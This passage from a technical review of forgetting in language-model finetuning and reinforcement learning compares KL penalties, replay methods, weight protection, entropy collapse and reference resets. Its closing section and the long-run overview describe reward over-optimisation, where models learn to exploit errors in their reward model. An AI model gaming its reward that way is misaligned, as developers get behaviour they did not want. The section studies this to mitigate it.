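Direct tests of the penalty have mixed results. In supervised finetuning, it helped on short writing tasks in Riemer and colleagues' tests but stopped Han and colleagues' models from learning Korean. In GRPO, where the model drifts little, it usually made no difference in Chen and colleagues' tests. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on their seven tasks fell only from 60.0 to 59.5 percent, but training became unstable on the later tasks, and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the score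 after step-by-step reasoning was 74.2 without the penalty and 88.5 with it. A penalty can therefore protect abilities that the seven-task average doesn't measure.

These results make sense if a KL penalty mainly removes drift that the new task doesn't need. Writing headlines needs little drift, while learning Korean needs a lot.

Replay also casts doubt on the claim that KL on the new task determines forgetting. Riemer and colleagues' replay and Han and colleagues' change to the optimiser both cut forgetting sharply, usually with little loss of learning. Neither group reported KL on the new task for these comparisons, but the similar learning suggests that KL did not fall nearly as much as forgetting did. The relation in *RL's Razor* may hold only among runs that do nothing specific to protect old skills.

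It also covers one round from one starting model, and Luo and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can itself cause forgetting over a series of tasks.

### When improvement requires large drift

A model that keeps improving may have to move a long way from where it started. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula for the least drift needed to raise the success rate on a prompt from z to a:

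a · log(a/z) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − z)).

This is the divergence with the new model first, as in the usual KL penalty. The forgetting curve in *RL's Razor* uses the divergence with the original model first, and its minimum has the same form with a and z exchanged. The table shows the least drift, in nats, needed to reach 90 percent.

| Original success rate | New model first | Original model first |
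|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1 percent | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| One in a million | 12.1 | 2.3 |

Dividing the improvement into many small rounds doesn't lower these figures, because they compare only the first and last models. The usual penalty therefore grows as the model learns to solve problems that were further out of the starting model's reach. But the measure in *RL's Razor* is nearly the same for a problem that the starting model solved once in a hundred attempts as for one that it almost never solved.

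If drift itself causes forgetting, a model that keeps learning such problems will keep losing old abilities, and a KL penalty can only slow both the learning and the loss. But if the damage comes mainly from unnecessary drift, as it may, a model could move very far on new tasks and still keep its old skills, as long as training didn't change its behaviour on other prompts. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* offers some support for this second possibility. It describes training image models on jigsaw puzzles, a task absent from their pretraining data. SFT taught the task quickly but caused catastrophic forgetting, while reinforcement learning was slower but preserved prior knowledge.

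The experiments on the KL relation do not settle which account is right. Shenfeld and colleagues list larger models and more varied tasks as untested, and their quadratic curves can't safely be extrapolated beyond the runs that produced them, because a score can't keep falling once the ability has gone. The largest divergences in this dispute are for Countdown, where SFT on Llama-3.2-1B reached 1,255 nats but caused about as much forgetting as SFT on IFEval did at 61 nats. GRPO never went above 71 nats in those measurements. A useful test would keep training one model with reinforcement learning until it had drifted as far as the SFT models, and measure its old abilities along the way.

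## Experiments on sequences of tasks

Training on a sequence of tasks comes closer to sustained self-improvement than a single round of finetuning does. The experimenter trains a model on one task, continues training the resulting weights on a second, and so on, testing the model on all earlier tasks after each stage. Most of these sequences have only four to fifteen tasks. People also chose the tasks and supplied the correct answers or rewards, which a self-improving model might not have.

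### Scoring a chain

Three numbers summarise most of these experiments:

- **Learning accuracy** is the average score on each task immediately after training on it.
- **Final accuracy** is the average score on all tasks at the end of the chain.
- **Forgetting** is the average drop between those two points, over every task except the last. Many papers report it with the opposite sign and call it backward transfer.

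For a chain of T tasks, they are related by

final accuracy = learning accuracy − ((T − 1)/T) · forgetting.

Suppose a model scores 80, 70 and 60 on three tasks just after learning each, and 60, 65 and 60 at the end of training. Its learning accuracy is 70, its forgetting is 12.5 (the average drop on the first two tasks) and its final accuracy is 61.7. A low forgetting score is hard to interpret without the learning accuracy. Many experimenters also train one model on all the tasks at once, as a rough upper limit on accuracy.

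The forgetting average mixes old tasks with recent ones. The first four tasks in a five-task chain are followed by an average of 2.5 later tasks, compared with 7.5 for the first fourteen in a fifteen-task chain. If every later task lowered scores on earlier tasks by the same number of points, average forgetting would be three times as high in the longer chain.

### Replaying the model's own correct answers

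Ordinary replay mixes in old prompts with their original answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the old prompts but replaced the answers with the model's own. (They are a different team from the one behind *Retaining by Doing*.) Their method, OPR, has four steps:

1. After each task, the current model writes one response to each of a set of old prompts.
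2. A program scores the responses with the old task's own metric, such as whether the answer is correct.
3. The highest-scoring responses go into the replay buffer, in equal numbers for each old task.
4. The model trains on the buffer and the next task's data with plain SFT.

A second version ranks responses by the model's confidence, defined as its average log-probability per token, so it needs no correct answers for the old prompts.

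The test used TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying statements by central bankers, summarising council meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 training examples. At a replay rate of 1 percent, OPR adds only 50 old examples per stage, so by the eighth task, each of the seven earlier tasks gets about seven examples. The table shows forgetting and final accuracy at that rate.

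| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, no remedy | 13.9 / 57.7 | 17.1 / 50.8 |
| Ordinary replay | 4.3 / 65.5 | 5.4 / 58.3 |
| OPR, ranked by reward | 2.3 / 66.1 | 2.9 / 59.3 |
| OPR, ranked by confidence | 2.1 / 65.1 | 2.7 / 59.1 |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | 1.0 / 61.2 | 1.3 / 54.2 |

OPR nearly halved the forgetting that remained with ordinary replay, but it raised final accuracy, averaged over the eight tasks, by less than a point. The overall accuracies that Chen and colleagues report differ from these averages for several methods and give OPR a lead of about 3 points. In their Qwen3-8B results, the confidence version scores exactly 2.58 points higher than on Qwen2.5 on every task. Separate training runs would almost never produce that pattern, so it is safer to set the Qwen3 results aside.

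OPR's advantage in accuracy over ordinary replay disappeared with more replay. At a replay rate of 10 percent on Qwen2.5, the reported final accuracy was 65.9 with OPR and 66.1 with ordinary replay, although forgetting was lower with OPR (0.65 points, compared with 1.37).

At the same 10 percent rate, the group filled the buffer with the lowest-scoring responses instead of the highest. Forgetting rose to 3.47 points, worse than with ordinary replay. A model's own text therefore doesn't protect an old task if the answers are bad, since SFT then trains the model on its own mistakes. The abstract attributes OPR's success to the on-policy text, while the discussion of this test calls the reward filter decisive. A buffer of unfiltered responses would have helped to separate the two effects, but the group compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

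OPR may help because self-generated replay acts, on average, as a KL penalty. Here the penalty applies to old prompts, where it helps most, and the filter changes the target from all of the old model's responses to only the correct ones. Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how far each update can move the model, but it covers only the replayed part of the batch, not the new task's data, which cause most of the forgetting.

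Two features of OPR could matter in a much longer chain of tasks. A fixed buffer of 50 examples would hold about one for every two earlier tasks by the hundredth task. The latest model also generates the buffer's responses each time, so an error can pass from one buffer to the next. Ranking responses by reward removes many errors, but ranking by confidence keeps the high-confidence ones. On one of the arithmetic tasks, Qwen2.5 ended at 59.6 percent with the confidence version and 65.0 percent with ordinary replay.

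### Self-distillation and the task it failed to learn

SDFT, the self-distillation method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT, forgot least in the table but ended with lower accuracy than any form of replay. Idan Shenfeld, Mehul Damani and others proposed it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), for cases where a developer has example answers but no reward. At each token of the model's own response, training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher, the copy of the model that has seen the example answer. The model learns from the example only through the teacher, which phrases things much as the model would, so it doesn't have to copy an unfamiliar style.

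On MeetingBank, the task of summarising council meetings, SDFT finished 23 to 32 points below ordinary replay, depending on the model. Its low forgetting score means it never learned the task. If Qwen2.5 had learned to summarise as well with SDFT as with ordinary replay and then lost 32 points, that loss alone would have added 4.6 points to its forgetting, but its total forgetting was 1.0. The training loss also stayed high on MeetingBank, code completion and German simplification.

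Chen and colleagues think that the teacher passes on its own invented details and that it keeps the model from changing as much as these tasks require. The second explanation fits the data. MeetingBank's reference summaries follow a house style full of contract numbers and dates, some of which do not appear in the transcript. SFT can teach a model that style, but a teacher that writes like the original model makes it harder to learn. A KL penalty caused the same difficulty in the Korean experiments.

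The result may not apply to SDFT in general. Chen and colleagues describe their version as ordinary SFT with an added KL term, rather than learning from the teacher alone. They also limited training sequences to 2,048 tokens, and the average MeetingBank transcript has 3,550. Truncating the transcripts would affect every method, but it might hurt SDFT more if the teacher's prompt also had to include the example summary.

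### When to replay

The effect of replay may also depend on when it happens. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule from research on human memory, in which people review new material after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. The method measures how far the trainable weights move at each training step and counts the total over the first 24 steps of a task as one "day". Replay takes place whenever the running total reaches the next day on the schedule, so a task that changes the weights quickly triggers replay after fewer steps.

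During replay, FOREVER also penalizes the squared distance between the model's current weights and its weights at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights have been changing quickly.

The group tested a chain of five text classification tasks and two chains of fifteen, with 1,000 training examples per task and a buffer of 2 percent. The table shows forgetting and final accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over several task orders.

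| Training | Five tasks | Fifteen tasks, long-sequence benchmark | Fifteen text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.6 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 36.0 | 27.4 / 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 10.3 / 51.0 | 13.8 / 44.8 | 18.6 / 32.9 |
| Ordinary replay | 8.0 / 65.8 | 11.4 / 65.1 | 14.1 / 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 4.7 / 72.9 | 5.0 / 69.4 | 2.9 / 42.1 |
| All tasks at once | – / 77.4 | – / 77.8 | – / 48.2 |

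Both kinds of replay ended with higher accuracy than elastic weight consolidation on all three chains. FOREVER forgot much less than ordinary replay, but it also learned a little less on the two longer chains, where its learning accuracy, calculated with the formula above, was about 2 points lower on the first and 3 on the second.

Feng and colleagues compared schedules with the same total amount of replay to isolate the effect of timing, using one order of the text-generation tasks. Final accuracy was 42.5 with the human schedule, 42.3 with gaps that simply doubled, 40.9 with equal gaps and 37.2 with the human schedule reversed. Replaying early in each new task, while the weights are changing fastest, seems to help, and the exact intervals matter little. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 39.9, so the penalty contributed at least as much as choosing the human schedule over equal gaps.

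The comparison with human memory is loose, because the schedule restarts with every new task and an old task's age doesn't affect when the model sees it again. A developer therefore can't use the schedule to decide how often to replay the first task while training on the fiftieth.

These chains offer a hint about whether forgetting levels off. If each later task caused the same loss, forgetting would have tripled between five tasks and fifteen. On the long-sequence benchmark, it was 1.4 times as high as on the shorter chain with ordinary replay, and about the same with FOREVER. That is encouraging, but the two chains contain different tasks, and forgetting was also only 1.4 times as high with no remedy. Scores that have already collapsed can't fall much further, so slower growth in forgetting doesn't always mean that a model is keeping its abilities.

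### Replay with 100 billion tokens per language

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tested replay with far more data than a thousand examples per task. They pretrained models with Llama's architecture on one language after another, using 100 billion tokens per language, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest finetuning set behind the 1 percent rule from Bethune and colleagues.

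Replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting in experiments that varied the size of the model or the number and diversity of the tasks. It was combined with gradient alignment, which favours updates that help on both old and new examples over updates that help on one at the expense of the other. The version tested adds almost no computation or memory to ordinary replay.

They also compared replay with using the same compute for a larger model. A low rate of replay helped more than extra parameters did, but a high rate helped less. For a developer planning many rounds, this suggests that replay alone is an inefficient way to deal with a growing stock of old material, and that after a point the compute is better used for a larger model.

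### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests of forgetting under reinforcement learning, including the seven-task sequence that Lai and colleagues used, were too easy to pass. The datasets in that sequence were two to seven years older than the model, so the model had probably seen similar material in pretraining, and abilities established in pretraining may be hard to erase.

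The MRCL benchmark consists of five newer sets of problems that combine images and text. In order, the tasks are medical images, finding the shortest path on a map, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. Before training on these tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B generally gave the correct answers a lower probability than it did on the older ones. This is consistent with the model having seen less of the newer data, although harder questions would have the same effect. The datasets came out between May and October 2025, before Qwen3-VL's technical report in November, so the model may still have seen some of them.

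The group trained all the weights of Qwen3-VL at three sizes. GSPO is similar to GRPO but limits changes in the probability of whole responses instead of single tokens. CPO is the group's own method. Each cell in the table below gives learning accuracy, forgetting and final accuracy.

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 / 27.8 / 35.3 | 62.8 / 28.1 / 40.3 |
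| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.9 / 14.5 / 44.3 | 59.3 / 13.6 / 48.5 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 48.8 / 8.1 / 42.3 | 58.7 / 8.2 / 52.2 |
| GSPO | 64.7 / 18.5 / 49.9 | 70.1 / 17.7 / 55.9 |
| CPO | 65.3 / 14.4 / 53.8 | 69.7 / 3.0 / 67.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less than SFT models, but their losses were still considerable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the SFT models had to answer directly while the others could reason first.

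In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in GRPO reduced forgetting by about 40 percent at both model sizes, even though it applied only to new prompts. Whether it helped overall depended on the model. On the smaller one, it lowered learning accuracy by 7 points, and final accuracy fell. On the larger one, it lowered learning accuracy by less than a point, and final accuracy rose by almost 4 points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn.

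More than half of GRPO's forgetting came from the map task. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on that task fell from 46 to 11 percent as soon as training moved on to geometry, then changed little and ended at 15. The underlying skill may have declined much less than the score, because an answer counts only if every step of the path is right. On a ten-step path, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time succeeds 74 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds only 35 percent.

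### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo and colleagues designed CPO (continual policy optimization) to approximate a KL penalty on old prompts without storing those prompts. Weights that matter to a task tend to receive larger updates while the model learns it, so CPO treats the weights that moved most as the important ones. This avoids the extra computation that elastic weight consolidation uses to estimate how much each weight matters to the old task.

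After each task, a program adds the fastest-moving weights in every part of the network to a protected set S. The training loss on the next task becomes

reinforcement learning loss + (λ/|S|) · Σ |θₖ − θₖ,prev|, summed over the weights k in S,

where θₖ,prev is the weight's value at the end of the previous task. The penalty uses the absolute change instead of its square. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, so many weights can each move a little, and the changes add up. The absolute penalty pulls just as hard on a small change as on a large one, which keeps most protected weights almost still.

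CPO builds on GSPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it cut forgetting from 17.7 points to 3.0, lowered learning accuracy by only 0.3 points, and reached a final accuracy of 67.3. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.2, about the same as GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters. A squared penalty on the weights CPO protects reached only 57.4. With CPO, forgetting was 2.2 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and 14.4 on the smallest model, where CPO helped much less.

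The group also ran eleven tests of abilities outside the chain. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after CPO. But its score on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, dropped from 68.2 to 49.4 after CPO, compared with 59.9 after GSPO. CPO protects weights that moved during the five tasks, so it may not protect weights that only other abilities need.

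Five tasks are too few to show how CPO would behave in a long chain, because the protected set can only grow. Each task adds 2.5 percent of the weights to the set on the two larger models and 10 percent on the smallest. If these additions never overlapped, every weight would be protected after forty tasks on the larger models and after ten on the smallest. They probably do overlap, but at some point the protection should interfere with new learning. The reference values also reset after every task, so protected weights can still drift slowly over many rounds.

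### Robot models that barely forget

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting without using any remedy for it. They trained vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters. They trained it in simulation with GRPO and LoRA, without a KL penalty, on three sequences of five tasks each. The table gives forgetting and the final success rate, both in percentage points.

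| Training | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, no remedy | 0.3 / 81.2 | 1.0 / 93.2 | −2.4 / 89.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.7 / 66.1 | 0.1 / 82.6 | 0.8 / 86.6 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 0.6 / 80.2 | 4.5 / 88.8 | −0.2 / 88.8 |
| Replay of the earlier model's outputs | 4.7 / 73.4 | 0.8 / 89.1 | 0.7 / 87.6 |
| All tasks at once | – / 85.8 | – / 95.7 | – / 90.5 |

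Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when the group changed the camera angle, the lighting or the order of the tasks, and in chains of four tasks with two other robot models. Success on similar tasks outside the training chain usually went up. The group again reports high retention in a longer run of 30 tasks.

There was little forgetting for replay to prevent, and neither version of replay improved the final success rate. One version trained the model on expert demonstrations, which pulls it towards actions it might not have chosen. Neither version resembles OPR, so the result is weaker evidence against replaying a model's own successes.

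The low forgetting depended on all three parts of the recipe. With SFT instead of reinforcement learning, forgetting on the spatial tasks rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Without LoRA, it rose to 40.9 points. With a small network of 12 million parameters, it was 11.4 points, but this understates the loss because the network lost most of its ability on later tasks before it reached them. Its success rate fell from 66.8 percent before the chain began to 13.1 percent at the end.

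### What could reconcile the two results

Luo and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used GRPO without a KL penalty on chains of five tasks. Luo and colleagues measured about 14 points of forgetting, while Hu and colleagues, who trained robots, measured about zero. Neither the length of the chain nor the penalty can explain the gap. The robots didn't forget less just because they learned less, since they gained 24 points on the spatial tasks and 38 on the object tasks, compared with about 25 points on MRCL, before forgetting, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO.

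Task similarity is a more likely cause. One spatial task is to pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and put it on the plate, and another is to do the same with the bowl on the cookie box. Practice on one of these tasks often helps with the next. On the spatial and object tasks, average success on a task had already risen by 4 and 7 points, respectively, before the robot began training on it. MRCL goes from reading maps to geometry to jigsaws, with a different answer format each time, so updates for one task could more easily disrupt another.

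Familiarity probably contributes too. Hu and colleagues first finetuned each robot model on demonstrations from the same simulated setting, and picked tasks that it could already do some of the time. Reinforcement learning then mostly made existing behaviour more reliable. The results from Lai and colleagues also suggest a role for familiarity. Their seven tasks were more varied than the robot's but came from older datasets, and forgetting under GRPO was only 2.3 points. But no experiment has varied familiarity while holding the tasks' similarity and difficulty fixed, so it is plausible but unproven that earlier benchmarks were too familiar.

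The robots were also trained with LoRA, while Luo and colleagues trained the full model. Removing LoRA was enough to make the robots forget. LoRA's low rank does not seem to be the reason, because at rank 512 the changes to the weights were about as complex as in full finetuning, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. The total size of the changes differed much more and was about ten times larger in full finetuning.

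The learning rate may account for some of that difference. When Hu and colleagues removed LoRA, they kept the same rate, which was four times the one Luo and colleagues used for full finetuning. The robot's success rate fell from 57 percent to 7 percent, which looks more like a failed training run than ordinary forgetting. Full finetuning at a lower rate might have preserved much more.

Two fairly simple experiments would help settle the matter. One would train on MRCL with LoRA, and the other would train the robots without LoRA at several lower learning rates. If LoRA removed most of the forgetting on MRCL, developers could use it across very different tasks. If it didn't, the robot results would apply mainly to models that keep practising variations of one skill.

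## Long reinforcement learning runs and the KL penalty

Training on a sequence of tasks tests whether a model keeps old skills as it learns new ones. In a long reinforcement learning run, the mixture of tasks stays roughly the same while the number of updates grows. The model's responses can become nearly identical, the KL penalty can grow until it blocks further learning, and the model can learn to exploit errors in its reward. Developers have partial fixes for all three problems, but most of their experiments measured whether the model kept improving at its training tasks, and few checked whether it got worse at others.

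### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p(x) · log p(x).

A choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.4 nats if their probabilities are 86% and 14%, 0.2 nats at 95% and 5%, and 0.1 nats at 98% and 2%. Reinforcement learning lowers entropy because it keeps raising the probability of responses that scored well. Some of that decline is learning, and it counts as collapse only if the model stops exploring while there are still better responses to find.

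GRPO is especially vulnerable because it learns only from groups of responses with different rewards. If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, all the responses in a group of 16 will be correct 85 percent of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. The same is true if it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, except that the responses will all be wrong. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) saw this in *RETOOLSQL* when they trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Typically, only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups they tried at each step contained different rewards.

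In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of collapse in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. When they made two or four updates on each batch of responses, entropy fell very low within a few steps, and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update per batch, scores rose more slowly but ended higher over a 2,700-step run. Reusing a batch makes the later updates slightly off-policy, which the group blames for the damage. Changing the number of problems per batch or responses per problem made little difference.

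Several remedies act directly on entropy. PPO usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20 percent per batch, so a token at 0.8 can reach 0.96, but one at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises this limit to give rare tokens more room. An entropy bonus added by He and colleagues switches on whenever entropy drops below 0.2 nats and grows the longer it stays there. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from Nvidia, that DAPO's change, an adaptive bonus and a small KL penalty all slowed the collapse in entropy. The penalty helps because it pulls the model back towards a reference whose predictions are still varied. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

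A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint, which, unlike a reference reset, undoes any forgetting that has happened since. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to do research on the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt. Entropy collapsed within 25 steps, although each step covered 512 attempts and took about 25 minutes of generation later in the run. They returned to the checkpoint from step 20, lowered the learning rate and strengthened the entropy bonus. Entropy recovered, and the validation score reached 42.3 percent. Some of that improvement may come from allowing the agent more rounds in the test, since the reported score was 35.7 percent with 50 rounds instead of 75.

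### How a small penalty can stall learning

If the reference model and reward are fixed, the KL penalty eventually balances the reward and learning stops. Two features of GRPO can make this happen sooner.

One is the treatment of groups in which every response gets the same reward. He and colleagues point out that these groups add nothing to the reward part of the loss but still count towards the KL part. If four fifths of the groups are like this, the KL term has five times its intended weight relative to the reward. The share of such groups grows as the model masters its training problems. Skywork and Nvidia avoided the effect by dropping them.

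The other is the way GRPO estimates the divergence. For each sampled token, the code computes

r − log r − 1, where r = p_ref / p_current.

This estimate averages out to KL(current ‖ reference), but single values can be enormous, so a few rare tokens can make the penalty jump. Suppose the current model samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.0001, and the reference gives that token 0.5. Then r is 5,000 and the estimate is about 4,990. If the two probabilities were swapped, the estimate would be only 7.5. Even at a β of 0.0001, an estimate of 4,990 adds about 0.5 to that token's part of the loss, which is comparable to an ordinary GRPO reward signal.

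GRPO code usually differentiates this estimate directly, treating the sampled tokens as fixed. The gradient for one token is then (1 − r) · ∇ log p_current. Averaged over the current model's samples, the first part vanishes and the rest is

−Σ p_ref · ∇ log p_current,

which is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ current), with the models in the opposite order. (This is exact for the first update on each batch.) In practice, then, the penalty resists the loss of the reference model's responses to the training prompts more strongly than its written formula suggests.

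### Nvidia's prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL* is the best-known attempt to keep a model learning past these obstacles. The Nvidia team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. They trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with answers that a program could check. They set the KL penalty weight β to 0.0001 and raised the upper limit on the growth of a token's probability to 40 percent.

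The team monitored a set of validation scores and, when these fell or stalled, did a "hard reset", a reference reset that also clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Training consisted of eight successive runs.

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four domains, responses of up to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
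| 3 | Instruction-following data added | The model began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses got a little shorter, then gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per problem instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response lengths rose |
| 8 | Responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, 16 per problem | Small gains in hard maths, larger ones elsewhere |

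Average scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though the evaluation section gives slightly different figures for three of these. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in a box when the prompt asked for answer tags, and so failed even easy arithmetic. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no real progress. The validation set also came from the final benchmarks, so the decisions about when to intervene may have inflated the results slightly.

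The figure of "hundreds of thousands of steps" in the paper's introduction is hard to reconcile with its computing budget. About 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs is 500 hours, or roughly three weeks. If there were 200,000 steps, the model would have nine seconds per step to write at least 4,096 responses and go through four updates. Even if every update counts as a step, each batch would have only 36 seconds, so the true number of batches was probably much smaller.

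It is also unclear how much the reference reset contributed. The best evidence is the comparison after run 1. When the team kept training without a reset, scores on competitive programming dropped sharply, and when they reset and continued with the same settings, learning resumed. But a hard reset also clears the optimiser, and that alone might have restored stability. The later resets are weaker evidence because they came with new data, new rewards or more responses per problem.

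### What a reset gives up

Resetting the reference model restores learning because the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to the original. The penalty then keeps the model close to its state at the reset, including any existing damage, and drift accumulates over successive resets.

Nvidia's results are evidence that long training can be stable, but they provide very little evidence about retention. Every benchmark in *Scaling Up RL* belongs to one of the five trained domains, and none covers general factual knowledge, translation, safety or ordinary conversation. Each domain also stayed in the training mixture once introduced, so the model kept rehearsing it. The first two runs could have tested retention, because they left out instruction following while the team tracked IFEval scores, but the team used those scores to steer the training.

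Even without resets, a β of 0.0001 would have guaranteed almost no protection against forgetting. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tilting formula allows a response's probability to fall to exp(−10,000) times its original value. At this strength, the penalty mainly keeps training stable and varied.

A developer could try to get both stability and retention by resetting the reference model for new prompts while keeping the original model as the reference for old ones. Nvidia did not test this.

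### The dispute over keeping the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models avoid the problem of a stale reference by omitting the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* lists DAPO among several methods that do this, on the grounds that a model must move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. The paper's Nvidia team replies that this applies mostly to models fresh from pretraining. Their own model could already reason coherently, so keeping it near its starting point was useful.

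Skywork (He et al.) started from models in the same DeepSeek family and reached the opposite conclusion. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version with a penalty weight (β) of 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the original quickly fell towards zero, and its scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, stopped improving much. Without the penalty, the scores kept rising. Skywork therefore removed it from every training stage of its released models, whose average scores on maths and code rose by 14 to 15 points.

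The two results are compatible. Skywork's second stage still used the original model as its reference, with a β ten times Nvidia's. The experiment shows that a fixed reference can undo progress, which is the problem Nvidia's resets were meant to solve. Skywork did not report trying a reset there. It is less clear why the same β allowed the model to drift in the first stage and then pulled it back in the second. The reward may have become weaker relative to the penalty, since between stages Skywork removes problems the model has mastered.

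Neither side of that comparison provides much evidence about old abilities. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined them in *APO*, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes images as well as text. On MathVista, a test of visual maths, the model scored 57.8 before training, 60.5 after GRPO with a KL penalty and 64.1 after GRPO without one. The model trained without the penalty learned faster but later got worse at maths, and it scored lower on general benchmarks than the model trained with it. Hong and colleagues attribute both losses to forgetting. That is plausible for the general benchmarks, but the late decline in maths could equally be the kind of instability that Nvidia and Skywork saw in skills they were still training.

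They then tried to get the benefits of both by weakening the penalty only where the model had something difficult to learn. If a fraction d of the responses to a problem are wrong, the penalty on each correct response is multiplied by

1 − exp(e · (d − 1)).

This leaves 29 percent of the penalty when one response in eight is correct and 91 percent when seven in eight are. Wrong responses always carry the full penalty. The MathVista score rose to 66.1, higher than with the full penalty or no penalty. A further change to discourage long wrong answers brought it to 66.2, and the finished model also beat the original on two general benchmarks, by 7.2 and 1.3 points. But some of the training data covered general image tasks, so these gains don't measure retention alone.

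Another compromise is to start with a penalty and phase it out. Kakkar and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma 4 model with β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. It ended 2.1 points more accurate than a model trained with no penalty. Its entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 nats, while the entropy of the model without a penalty fell to 0.10 and that model's accuracy stalled. They did not compare the schedule with a constant penalty, so the experiment is better evidence for an early penalty than for phasing it out. After step 80 nothing in the loss kept the model close to its starting point, and they measured accuracy only on database queries.

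Ackermann and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams removed the KL penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. Developers can often do without it if they only want better maths scores and can check answers reliably. The case for keeping it is stronger when general abilities matter or the reward is easy to exploit.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward usually only approximates what the developer wants, and long training gives a model more chances to raise the reward in ways the developer doesn't want. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and optimised language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A KL penalty slowed training without reliably producing a better final model.

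Ackermann and colleagues used a similar set-up to test reference resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used the gold model to compare the summaries with human ones. They reset the reference every 200 updates and tuned β separately for training with and without resets. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained model's summary above the human one.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
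|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. No fixed β matched them on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which suggests that resets do more than loosen the penalty, since a smaller β would do that too. Another variant kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the current round, which in theory leads to the same optimum as resetting. It beat a fixed β but fell short of resets.

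Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to what happens late in each round. After a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the model settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. They found that the trained reward model agreed better with the gold model in this region. The next round starts there, and its penalty keeps the model close to that starting point. A decaying β also lets the model move away from its original position, but does nothing to keep it near the good region it has found.

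The proposed reason flat regions are safer is that a reward model's mistakes are often narrow spikes, where two nearly identical responses get very different scores, while human preferences presumably change more smoothly. The mathematical argument that flat regions are safer assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, so the case rests mostly on the experiments. Longer rounds generally gave better results, which implies that a developer should not reset too early, though they also took more compute.

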